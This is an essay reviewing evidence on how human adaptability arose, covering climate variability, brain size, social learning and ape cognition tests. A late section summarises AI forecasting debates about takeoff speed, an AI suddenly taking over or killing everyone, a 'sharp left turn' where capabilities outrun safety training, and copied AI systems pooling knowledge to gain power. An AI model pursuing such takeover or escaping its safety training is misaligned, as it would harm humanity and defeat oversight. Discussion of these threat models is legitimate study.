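This counts against the idea that instability generally produces new species. It is weaker evidence about flexibility, because a species can become more flexible without splitting into two. At Olorgesailie, the animals changed roughly as Potts would expect. About 85% of mammal species were replaced between roughly 394,000 and 320,000 years ago, and very large grazers gave way to smaller animals that ate both grass and leaves and needed less water. The null result could also reflect a lack of data, at least for hominins. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* found that the hominin fossil record is too sparse to give much chance of detecting an effect of long-term climate variability on brain size.

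None of those antelopes started making tools, a difference Potts explains by traits hominins already had, such as upright walking and a varied diet. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, reply that these starting traits then explain most of the outcome, and that the climate only provided an opportunity. This seems right about human uniqueness. Variability selection might explain why flexibility was an advantage, but not why only one lineage became so flexible.

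Ben-Dor and Barkai, who favour a rival theory based on the shrinking size of prey, make two further objections. First, a climate that swings back and forth gives evolution no direction, whereas human brains and tools mostly changed in one direction over two million years. This objection is stronger against the claim that variability explains everything about humans than against the claim that it explains their flexibility. If the swings grow larger, as Cohen and colleagues found they did, the pressure to be flexible can keep increasing even though the average climate stays the same. Second, variability doesn't explain how humans got the energy for a larger brain, since a drought makes a clever animal's brain more useful but also makes the brain harder to feed.

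### Do larger brains help animals cope?

If the benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks in changeable places, the same should be true in other animals, and introduced species again offer a test. Daniel Sol and colleagues found that introduced birds were more likely to establish themselves if they had large brains for their body size, and later found the same in mammals. *Smart Moves* extended the result to amphibians and reptiles in six of the seven world regions it covered.

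The exception was Australasia, where the smaller-brained species did better. *Smart Moves* suggests that food may be too scarce there for the benefits of a large brain to outweigh the energy it uses. That would fit the idea that flexibility helps only when an animal can get enough food to support it, but the explanation came after the result and needs a separate test. Establishing a population is also a modest achievement by human standards, since introduced mammals mostly stay in climates like the ones they came from.

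Studies of wild birds give similar results. *Behavioral flexibility* reports that Sol and colleagues also found lower adult mortality in birds with larger brains, even after allowing for body size and social structure. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* found that larger-brained birds live longer. The cognitive buffer hypothesis is that a large brain lets an animal invent or learn ways to survive trouble that would otherwise kill it. Longer lives also make a long period of learning more worthwhile, so large brains and long lives may each favour the evolution of the other.

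Grouse are a problem for this hypothesis because they live all year in cold, seasonal places, where a buffer should be most useful, yet they have small brains. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* uses them to show that animals can survive a changeable climate in more than one way. In winter many grouse live on twigs, buds or conifer needles, which are poor food but don't run out, and they have large guts to digest them. Human ancestors seem to have made roughly the opposite trade, with less gut and more brain. A hard climate alone doesn't determine which of these an animal evolves.

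It is also unclear whether birds evolved larger brains before or after they moved into difficult habitats. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* found that birds in more variable environments tend to have larger brains, though the link was weak in some lineages and a generalist way of life mattered as well. This pattern could arise because variable environments favoured larger brains or because larger-brained birds were better at moving into them. According to *How to behave when marooned*, a comparison of more than 1,900 bird species found larger brains on islands, while another study found that brain size didn't predict which of 40 species of crow and raven could colonise islands. This suggests that at least some birds evolved larger brains after they arrived, although crows all have fairly large brains, so comparing them may miss an effect of brain size that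 exists across birds in general.

Overall, the animal evidence suggests that larger brains often help animals survive in new or changeable places, but not always, and animals with smaller brains can do well there too. Most of these animals have to work things out largely for themselves, whereas humans can learn a great deal of what they need from other people. This makes a large brain much more useful to humans.

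### When copying beats genes and trial and error

An animal can get suitable behaviour from its genes, from its own experiments or from other animals. Instinct doesn't have to be learned, but it changes only over many generations. Experimenting lets an animal adjust to current conditions, but it takes time and is sometimes dangerous. Copying is quick and fairly safe, provided that the animal copied learned under conditions that still hold.

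Suppose, again with invented numbers, that knowing how to live in a place is worth 100 units of food, and that working it out alone uses up 30, which leaves 70. Copying a parent who worked it out uses up none, but the knowledge is worthless if conditions have changed since. If they change in one generation out of ten, copying yields 90 on average and beats trial and error. If they change every other generation, copying yields only 50, and trial and error is better. If they change once in ten thousand generations, copying works nearly every time, but so would an instinct, which doesn't need a long childhood or a parent to learn from. Learning from others therefore does best when conditions change too fast for genetic evolution to keep up but slowly enough for what parents know to stay useful.

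Copied knowledge goes out of date. If the environment changes in one generation out of ten, knowledge that a grandparent worked out and passed on unchecked is worth 81 on average. After four generations of copying, it is worth about 66, less than a person could get by experimenting. If everyone only copied, the population's knowledge would gradually stop matching its surroundings, so some people have to keep checking it.

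In practice people do both. Richerson and Boyd describe the two kinds of learning as complementary. Just after conditions change, individual experiments matter most, because good new methods are still rare. Once several methods are in use, learners can compare them and copy the best, and a good one spreads quickly. Copying is much more valuable when learners can choose whom to copy than in the example, where the child could learn only from a parent.

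Some ancient climate changes happened at about the right speed. During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by 7 to 16°C within a few decades and then cooled again, in cycles that usually lasted 500 to 2,000 years, or 25 to 100 human generations. The warming could make one generation's knowledge out of date, but what people learned afterwards would often have been worth handing down for centuries. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (Sánchez Goñi, 2020) reports the argument that such changes were too brief to reshape human bodies but could have prompted new kinds of toolkit. But the effects varied a lot by region and were weak in some places.

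The 20,000-year cycles behind Potts and Faith's unstable periods are less suited to favouring a generalist. Half a cycle is about 500 generations, which may be long enough for bodies to adapt to a wetter or drier climate. But local conditions could change much faster. The core from near Olorgesailie contains 30 ancient soils, which formed when the lake dried out, and Potts and colleagues estimate that each lasted between about 50 and 5,000 years. When a lake disappears for a few centuries, remembering what one's grandparents did about water is a better response than evolving a different body.

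Social learning may also explain how humans got enough food to support a large brain. Richerson and Boyd argue that inherited tools and techniques let young people get far more food than they could by their own ingenuity, and that humans couldn't otherwise support such large brains or long childhoods. The argument needn't be circular, even though people need a fairly large brain to learn those techniques, because brains and techniques could have developed together in small steps. Even the simple stone flakes of two million years ago would have made it easier to get at meat, and a slightly better-fed group could have supported children who took slightly longer to grow up.

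## Is the adaptability in individual minds or in culture?

Brains and the techniques passed down between generations probably developed together, but researchers disagree about which does more to let people live almost anywhere. Some say humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they survive by reasoning their way through the problems they meet in their surroundings. Others say humans occupy a "cultural niche", meaning that they survive mainly by learning what earlier generations found out.

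### Improvising and inheriting

John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the cognitive niche in 1987, and Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker later developed the idea. On their view, most animals have "dedicated intelligence", mental mechanisms that each deal with one recurring problem, such as finding food or choosing a mate. Only humans also have "improvisational intelligence". They can work out cause and effect in an unfamiliar place and imagine the result of an action before trying it, which lets them invent a trap or extract a poison. Pinker describes such methods as "devised on the fly in endless combinations suitable to the local ecology". Hunters can redesign a snare within a week, while an antelope population needs many generations to evolve a defence against it.

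Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) quote that passage in *The cultural niche* and disagree with it. They accept that the average human is probably cleverer than the average chimpanzee, but argue that no individual is nearly clever enough to work out how to survive in even one habitat. They also point out that other animals vary a lot in cleverness, but none has a range like ours. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys easily outdo opossums, yet chimpanzees live only in equatorial Africa while opossums live across much of the Americas.

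Both accounts allow for reasoning and for learning from others. They differ mostly over how well people understand the techniques they use. On the cognitive account, somebody worked out why a technique was good, and others learned the technique along with the reason. On the cultural account, techniques can improve over generations until none of their users could fully explain why they work so well.

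### Marooned on King William Island

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter months there average between −25 and −35°C, and there are no trees to burn.

The Inuit of the region wore caribou skins from animals killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They wore five layers of stockings and boots. Women sewed the seams with bone needles finer than the thread, so that the thread plugged each hole and kept water out. Families wintered in snow houses on the sea ice, where a low entrance tunnel and a lining of skins let the air inside reach 10 to 20°C. They heated the houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat through a wick of moss.

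Getting the fat was even harder. A hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell whether a seal still used it, and feel its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole again, fixed a bit of down over the gap, and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. These skills are hard to improvise one at a time because they depend on each other. A newcomer who reinvented the lamp but not the seal hunt would have no fuel for it and couldn't melt ice for drinking water.

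In 1845 the British explorer Sir John Franklin sailed for the Canadian Arctic with two ships, 128 men and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island. When food ran short the crews set out on foot, and all of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen, a Norwegian, spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

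Boyd and colleagues treat such expeditions as natural experiments, in which people with ordinary human brains have a strong reason to improvise but still fail. Franklin's expedition is a rough experiment, though. His men lived on ships' stores at first, so they had little need to learn until they were already weak, and lead from their tinned food may have made them weaker. There were also more than a hundred of them, and the island could not easily have fed that many extra hunters, however skilled, whereas Amundsen had six companions. The contrast does show that intelligent adults can starve where local people live well, and that a willing teacher makes a large difference. But we can't infer much from sailors' failure over two or three years about what people might work out over one lifetime or several.

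The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide a better test, because they were already experts at living in the Arctic. Explorers who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 found that they had no kayaks, fish spears or bows, and that their snow houses lacked the long entrance that keeps heat in. An epidemic in the 1820s had apparently killed the older people who knew how to make these things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. They remembered kayaks and bows but couldn't recreate them. In about 1862, some Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

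This is fairly strong evidence that a small group can forget something useful and fail to reinvent it. It doesn't prove that the Polar Inuit lacked the ability, since hungry people have little time or driftwood for failed attempts at building kayaks. They also survived for about forty years without the tools, so some Arctic tools must be helpful rather than essential. *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes, 2016), a profile of Joseph Henrich, describes his view that people depend on a "collective brain" and that larger, better-connected populations can produce more technology. On this view, the epidemic would have damaged the collective brain without making the survivors any less clever.

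### Somebody had to find each improvement

The first people to reach the Arctic had no experienced locals like the Netsilik to learn from. They probably moved north slowly, with clothing and weapons that already worked in somewhat milder places, but someone still had to make every change that the new conditions required. We can't tell from the stories of lost explorers how much those first arrivals understood.

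The usual example of a technique that nobody understood is the long preparation that makes bitter manioc safe to eat. According to Holmes, few people in the Amazon have seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody departs from the procedure. Boyd and colleagues describe a similar example from Fiji, where taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating the sea creatures most likely to contain dangerous toxins. The women all observe the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

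These examples show that people can use a technique well without understanding it, but not that its inventors were equally ignorant. Most people can't explain how their phone works, but its engineers can. Similarly, people could have forgotten a sensible reason for soaking manioc while continuing to soak it. Some steps may also be easier to discover than others. Anyone could have noticed if an early step made the roots less bitter. Blind copying of healthy families seems more plausible than insight for later steps that removed cyanide in amounts too small to taste.

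Copying can improve a technique without any insight if people choose well whom to copy. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots further than yours. You copy its thickness, its taper and the way he plaited the sinew, though only the plaiting made a difference. If you then copy another detail from the best hunter in the next village, your bow may end up better than either of theirs.

The best-documented case involves both luck and reasoning. When guns reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could pick up the gun and aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't work. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. They made theirs badly and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline,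 where they turned out to steady the kayak very well. Over the next fifty years, other hunters refined this accidental design into the modern kayak keel.

Boyd and colleagues tell this story to show how much invention depends on accident and prestige. It also supports the cognitive account, because Reimer identified the problem, thought of two possible solutions and borrowed one from a different kind of boat. The people who made the lucky mistake were already working on the right problem, and they noticed when it was solved.

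There is also a theoretical reason why culture needs people who find things out. Defenders of the cognitive niche suggest that copying helps simply because it spreads the effort of each discovery over many people. In the earlier example, trial and error yields 70 units of food and copying a parent yields 90. Copiers do better at first, so they become more common. But more of them then copy other copiers, and their average return falls to 70. At that point copying no longer has any advantage, and the population, which now contains many copiers, is no better off than before the first one appeared.

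This result is known as Rogers's paradox, after the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Boyd and colleagues conclude that culture makes a population better adapted only if it also increases the supply of good methods. It might do so by letting people experiment when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't, or by letting each generation start from the previous generation's best bow. Copying the most successful people, as in the uncle example, would also help. This weakens a simple version of the cognitive account, but it also means that a population of pure imitators wouldn't adapt well.

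### Testing toddlers and apes

If humans are special mainly because they learn from each other, small children should be much better than apes at social tasks but not at physical ones. If humans are simply more intelligent, children should be better at both. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. They chose that age because the children could walk and talk but hadn't yet been to school.

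Each child or ape did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. In the physical tasks they had to follow a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, pick the larger of two quantities, or judge which tool would work. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find food, and solving a puzzle after watching a demonstration. The scores are the average percentage of correct responses:

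| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special social skills for taking part in a culture and use those skills to acquire most of their other abilities.

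Much of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from learning by demonstration, which the researchers measured with only three trials. Without it, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The two groups tied on causes and tools partly because differences between the tasks cancelled out. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%), while the children were better at the three tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues admit that humans may therefore be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be close to the cognitive niche account.

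The children's age allows another explanation. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while a child of two and a half has most of its mental growth still to come. Adult humans reason about physical causes far better than chimpanzees do. They may have learned to do so from other people, as Herrmann and colleagues suggest, or human reasoning may mature late.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, a later critique of studies that reported a human advantage, objects that researchers tested apes in cages and humans outside them, and that the two groups also differed in age, preparation and how they were chosen. Some of this applies to Herrmann and colleagues' study, in which some of the apes sat behind mesh, while each child had a parent in the room and an experimenter of its own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks had found no sign that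 a human partner put apes at a disadvantage, and that the children were shyer than the apes. This answers the worry that the apes were nervous, but not that the children had spent two years practising with human gestures. Dogs, which have also lived with people, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks of this kind and worse on physical ones, so an animal can evidently be good at reading human signals without building up a culture.

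The same tests have also given surprisingly similar results for very different animals. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and got scores largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens on an adapted version. Monkeys and ravens may be as clever as apes, or the tests may be too coarse to detect the difference. If the tests are too coarse, a tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weak evidence that their physical reasoning is equal. Coarse tests are a much less plausible explanation for the gap in learning from a demonstration.

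### How clever does a copier have to be?

Learning from others takes some ability of its own, and a small improvement in it can matter a great deal. If people copy a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of successful copies before somebody gets it wrong is

p ÷ (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy a skill passes to 9 people before it fails, at 95% to 19, and at 99% to 99. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar calculation in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay about how suddenly AI might improve. Ngo suggests culture may become useful quite abruptly once a species' memory, attention and social skills are good enough to keep errors rare.

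In *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, Taylor-Davies (2026) looked for a threshold of this kind in a computer model. Simulated foragers meet mushrooms that differ in two to six features, such as colour or spots, and a hidden rule determines which are safe to eat. A forager gains energy from a safe mushroom, loses it from an unsafe one, and dies if its energy runs out. Its "representational capacity" is the average number of features it can take in each time it sees a mushroom. Taylor-Davies put one forager that learned from others and one that didn't into a population of solitary learners, and compared how long the two lived.

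When capacity was very low, learning from others made little difference, because the others were only guessing. In simple environments it could do harm, because wrong information from a neighbour could spoil what a forager had learned for itself. When capacity was very high, everyone could work out the rule alone. Social learning helped most at intermediate capacity, when other foragers knew something worth learning but the problem was still hard. Simulations that let the two types of learner compete over many generations gave a similar result.

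So a species might fail to evolve social learning because its members don't know enough to be worth copying, even though they badly need help. This supports the view that culture can't start without a certain amount of individual intelligence. Taylor-Davies compares the finding to earlier work suggesting that cumulative culture also appears only above certain thresholds of individual problem-solving. The model doesn't cover accumulation, and it assumes that paying attention to others takes no effort or skill.

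Humans look like an exception, because they are very capable and still copy constantly. Taylor-Davies suggests that culture keeps making human surroundings more complicated, so people's abilities remain moderate compared with the problems they face. This seems plausible, since people now have to learn skills that nobody needed in the Stone Age, such as filing a tax return. But unless someone can measure complexity separately, almost any species that copies a lot could be said to have moderate ability for its environment.

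The obstacle for other apes may be social rather than mental. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that chimpanzees can imitate well enough but get few chances to watch an expert closely, because dominant animals don't tolerate it and groups are hostile to each other. A male chimpanzee might see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer man might see more than 300. Human foragers also change camps every 16 days on average and live among people they aren't related to. These social differences probably explain part of the gap, but they can't easily explain why sanctuary chimpanzees in Herrmann and colleagues' study copied the solution only 10% of the time, even with a patient demonstrator in front of them.

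The apparent difference between ape and human culture also depends on the standard of proof. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recalls the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers wanted proof of imitation or teaching before they would credit apes with culture, but asked for no such proof in humans. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that some animal traditions even build on earlier ones, so accumulation can't be what makes human culture special. But animal traditions soon stop developing, while human culture seems able to keep producing new things indefinitely.

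Morgan and Feldman suggest that this depends on how people think, particularly their ability to hold long sequences of steps in mind, with goals inside other goals. An Inuit bow-maker needs sinew to strengthen the bow, so someone has to kill a caribou, skin it, and clean and twist the fibres, though none of these steps resembles making a bow. An animal that can't plan or follow such a sequence can't learn it from others, however carefully it watches.

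Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, argues that much of the same openness comes from communication. When people talk or point, they make it obvious that they want to convey something, and others try to work out what it is. This lets people communicate about almost anything, including things that aren't present. Scott-Phillips finds no compelling evidence that human minds evolved specifically to pass on culture. Culture may instead spread somewhat as diseases do, without people having evolved to spread it.

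If open-ended planning or communication is the crucial ability, then human adaptability depends on both individual minds and culture. Individuals have the ability, but what they can do with it depends on what other people have already learned. The example of the exchanged newborns fits this well, because each girl was born with the ability and learned what the people around her already knew.

### Why AI forecasters argue about chimpanzees

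People who forecast AI progress care about this question because humans are the only known case of a mind becoming general enough to take over the world. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, and the human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If better individual reasoning caused the takeover, a fairly small gain in generality brought an enormous gain in power, and the same might happen with AI.

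If accumulated culture caused human dominance, that dominance is weaker evidence that a more adaptable AI would dominate. People needed thousands of generations to build up the knowledge to reach the moon, and a slightly cleverer person born in the Stone Age could not have gone there. An AI that learned slightly better than people might then be more like a very good new colleague than a new dominant species.

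*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Hanson argued that AI would transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had, while Yudkowsky thought the change could be very sudden. Forecasters call this period of rapid change the "takeoff".

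Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff would be slower, because someone will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that version will already have a huge effect. His "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. It means that world output will double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year.

Christiano argues that human progress was sudden because evolution hadn't been selecting for the ability to develop technology. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at science or at passing on knowledge, so natural selection left some easy improvements unmade. Once human ancestors began to benefit from these abilities, progress came quickly. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If they make such improvements as soon as they can, as he expects, progress in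 usefulness would be much smoother than in human evolution.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a long online exchange. Yudkowsky argued that the human case shows what kinds of mind are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls our "brain tech", but no chimpanzee has got 10% of the way to the moon. Natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, yet a brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also learn to build nuclear power plants. He concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make a vast number of tasks possible at once, and that AI developers might stumble on something similar.

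Yudkowsky also pointed out that a gradual change can have a sudden effect. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons will have died out after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, there will be about 22 million. Similarly, an AI just good enough at improving itself to keep the process going might behave very differently from one that fell slightly short. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay close to its usual trend until an AI of this kind suddenly kills everyone.

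The reactor example shows that a jump is possible, but not that AI research has such a threshold or is near it. Christiano answered that AI should overtake human researchers when it is working about as fast as they are. He thought it might then take another year or so to become twice as useful, and that people would see the acceleration before it became extreme. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress well enough to identify that moment.

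Ngo found Christiano's explanation plausible but not fully convincing. Evolution may have overlooked culture in other apes, or culture may be nearly useless to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. In the second case, even a breeder selecting for culture would have seen a sudden jump. As very rough estimates, Ngo gave the first explanation a 45% chance of being the main reason other species lack advanced culture, and the second 40%. Ngo also doubted that people would avoid similar oversights, since AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book about them appeared in 1969. A commenter replied that developers' aims matter more than their cleverness, and that usefulness should rise fairly steadily as long as they keep choosing the more useful system.

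Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives the most direct version of the cultural account. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its safety training doesn't keep up with. Pope argues that in most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information forward. Once humans began to pass on some of what they learned, they could use an enormous amount of learning that would otherwise have been lost. This would explain a sudden jump in human abilities without a sudden change in the brain.

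Pope thinks AI has no comparable reserve to draw on. Developers train each new model from scratch, discarding the computation spent on the last one, but each leading model uses so much more than its predecessor that reusing the old work would save relatively little. In Pope's view, the human jump came from fixing a defect in how animals inherit information, and AI doesn't have that defect.

If Pope is right that culture made humans powerful, the case for a sudden jump from a small gain in individual intelligence is weaker, but a large group of connected AI systems could still take off quickly. People learn slowly, forget, die, and can read only a tiny part of what others have written. AI systems can be copied with everything they have learned, and thousands of copies could work on a problem and share the results. A population of AI systems that was much better than people at culture might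 therefore become powerful too.

The two forecasts were hard to tell apart in the short run. In 2021 Christiano thought coding assistants weren't yet useful, and predicted they would improve step by step until they greatly sped up programming. They have since gotten better over many releases, much as he expected. But Yudkowsky had expected several jumps in their ability too, and was most confident about a later stage, when AI systems can do most of the work of improving themselves.

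## Can adaptability be the cause, or does something else explain it?

The claim that adaptability made humans dominant is circular if the only evidence of their adaptability is that they live almost everywhere. The same explanation would then fit any widespread species, including one that spread by luck.

### Measuring adaptability separately

Saying that humans spread because they were adaptable can't explain much unless we can measure their adaptability independently of how far they spread. Molière mocks a similar explanation in a play where a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep. The joke is a little unfair, because the answer does identify the opium as the cause, rather than, say, the wine the patient took with it. Similarly, explaining human spread by adaptability rules out some alternatives, such as a mild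 climate that suited humans everywhere.

Ben-Dor and Barkai find the same weakness in some well-known theories of human evolution. The social brain hypothesis, for example, holds that primate brains grew so that primates could keep track of relationships in larger groups. Nobody can count the members of an extinct group, so researchers estimate its size from the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. The results will therefore show large brains and large groups together, whether or not they occurred together in the past.

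One measure of adaptability that doesn't depend on where a species lives would be how fast it learns an unfamiliar task. In *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a version of a card-sorting test in which players infer a changing rule from feedback. Well-trained macaques learned three times more slowly than humans. This difference could help to explain where each species lives.

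Such tests are hard to make fair. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes an argument that apparent differences in intelligence between vertebrate species come largely from how well each species perceives the task, how easily it can make the required movements and how much it wants the reward. Practice also affects the results. In a classic experiment, monkeys learned which of two objects to choose, then did the same with many new pairs. They chose correctly on the second try about 65% of the time on early pairs and 98% of the time after about 60 pairs. An adult human who has played games since childhood probably has a similar head start on any new puzzle.

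A useful measure of adaptability also has to predict which species spread, and the best data on this come from birds. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (Wang and Liu, 2021) compared the outcomes of 12,269 introductions of 247 bird species outside their native ranges with reports in 204 ornithology journals of birds eating new foods or finding new ways to get food. The more inventive species established themselves more often, and only the size of the founding population mattered more among the factors tested. New techniques predicted success better than new foods did. The reasoning may be slightly circular, because more people watch and report on birds that have settled in many countries.

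Comparisons between close relatives give less support to the idea that adaptability is the cause. Great-tailed grackles are rapidly expanding their range in North America, while boat-tailed grackles, which eat much the same food, are not. Yet Logan (2025), in *Behavioral flexibility is similar in two closely related species*, reports that the two species switched between foods about equally often. In great-tailed grackles, more frequent switching goes with faster learning. With only eight boat-tailed grackles, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the researchers couldn't test how fast those birds learned because the automatic feeders didn't work. But earlier work on great-tailed grackles also found that birds at the edge of the range were no more flexible on average than birds further in, though they were more persistent.

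Lizards give a similar result. *Cognitive processes are robust to early environmental conditions in two lizard species* found that an invasive skink learned no faster than a relative that has spread much less. Earlier studies had found that the invasive skink was more inclined to explore. A species may therefore spread further than its relatives because it is bolder or more persistent, even if it learns no faster.

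Flexibility may not be a single ability. According to *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, songbird species known for inventing new feeding techniques were better at solving problems in captivity, but a record of trying new foods did not predict problem-solving performance.

The claim that adaptability explains humans' geographic range needn't be circular, because researchers can measure learning and inventiveness without looking at range. But to show that these abilities explain the range, they would have to give comparable tests to a large number of mammals, and they can't test *Homo erectus*, which is extinct.

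### Language, cooperation, hands and fire

In *The Unstoppable Human Species*, the archaeologist John Shea compares single-cause accounts of human success to a Popeye cartoon. In these accounts, roughly, our ancestors leave the woods, get eaten by carnivores, and then acquire fire, tools or large-scale cooperation, which does for them what spinach does for Popeye. Shea thinks researchers tell such stories partly because the stories follow the pattern of folktales and partly because academics specialise.

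Shea instead credits a set of skills that includes a strong and precise grip, endurance on two legs, speech and unusual sociability. In Shea's view, other hominins had these skills too, but our ancestors used them better. That claim is circular unless it rests on evidence other than our ancestors' survival. Shea's evidence includes the boats, complex projectile weapons and symbolic objects that *Homo sapiens* took beyond Africa.

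Language is perhaps the strongest candidate for a single cause, because no other living species has anything quite like it. If earlier hominins could speak, as Shea believes, then language existed for a long time without making any of them dominant. But speech doesn't fossilise, so it is uncertain whether they could.

Language probably wouldn't be enough by itself either. If dolphins could talk as well as we do, they could warn each other about nets and tell their young about every good fishing ground, but they still couldn't light a fire or make a harpoon. Language helps people largely by spreading what one person has learned, which makes the whole group more adaptable. It also helps them plan an ambush or settle a quarrel, which would give a group power even if its surroundings never changed.

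Cooperation is much more common among animals. Scientific American's *Early Humans Used Brain Power, Innovation and Teamwork to Dominate the Planet* reports on a workshop whose organisers gave cognition, culture and cooperation as joint explanations of human success. One participant, the anthropologist Joan Silk, noted that other primates cooperate too. Ants cooperate on a far larger scale, in colonies that can number millions, and they live on every continent except Antarctica. But they are divided into thousands of species, each with its own way of life. A colony of leafcutter ants can't switch to herding aphids, whereas the same hundred people can hunt a whale in spring and build a hall in summer.

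Human cooperation is powerful partly because it is flexible, but it also gives people power that has little to do with adaptability. A thousand people acting together can usually drive out a hundred who are just as adaptable.

Skilled hands and tools were not enough by themselves either, since other animals have used stone tools for thousands of years. *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* (Proffitt, Reeves and Bandini, 2026) reports that chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire have cracked nuts with stones for about 4,300 years and capuchin monkeys in Brazil have used stone tools for at least 3,000. Sea otters open shellfish with stones. Tool use can be a result of adaptability as well as a source of it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tourists stopped feeding some long-tailed macaques of a subspecies not previously known to use tools, and the monkeys began using stones to get food.

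*Paranthropus*, a hominin with huge teeth, lived alongside early *Homo* and died out about a million years ago. Its fossils are found with stone tools more often than *Homo* fossils are. Based on one species' broad fingertips and strong thumb muscles, Key suggests that it may have relied more on small hand-held flakes than *Homo erectus* did. If so, dexterity and sharp tools were not enough to prevent its extinction.

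Proffitt and colleagues consider this evidence equivocal. They also point out that when archaeologists are unsure which hominin made a tool, they usually credit *Homo*. This makes the reasoning circular again, because it assumes that the lineage that succeeded was the one with the tools.

Several hominins had fire but did not come to dominate the world. Davis, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, describes small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that can strike sparks, found near the village of Barnham. According to Nature Asia (2025), people had brought the pyrite there, which suggests they knew what it could do. Hominins probably used fire long before they could make it. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, date its use in South Africa to a period that ended nearly 800,000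 years ago. *Neandertal Cold Adaptation* describes hearths in Catalonia, probably built by Neanderthals, with underground channels that supplied air.

Fire makes people more adaptable by keeping them warm in cold places, making more kinds of food edible and helping them produce glue for tools. But *Use it or lose it* notes that early hominins somehow lived in northern Europe without it, and that several human groups have lost the ability to make fire in the last few hundred years. Fire also gives people direct control over their surroundings, by letting them keep predators away or burn a landscape to improve the hunting.

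None of the four capacities seems sufficient alone. Each helped people adapt and probably also added to human power in ways that had little to do with adapting. Adaptability is therefore largely what they produce together rather than a fifth candidate. So it reasonably explains how humans came to live in so many places, but only partly explains how they came to control those places.

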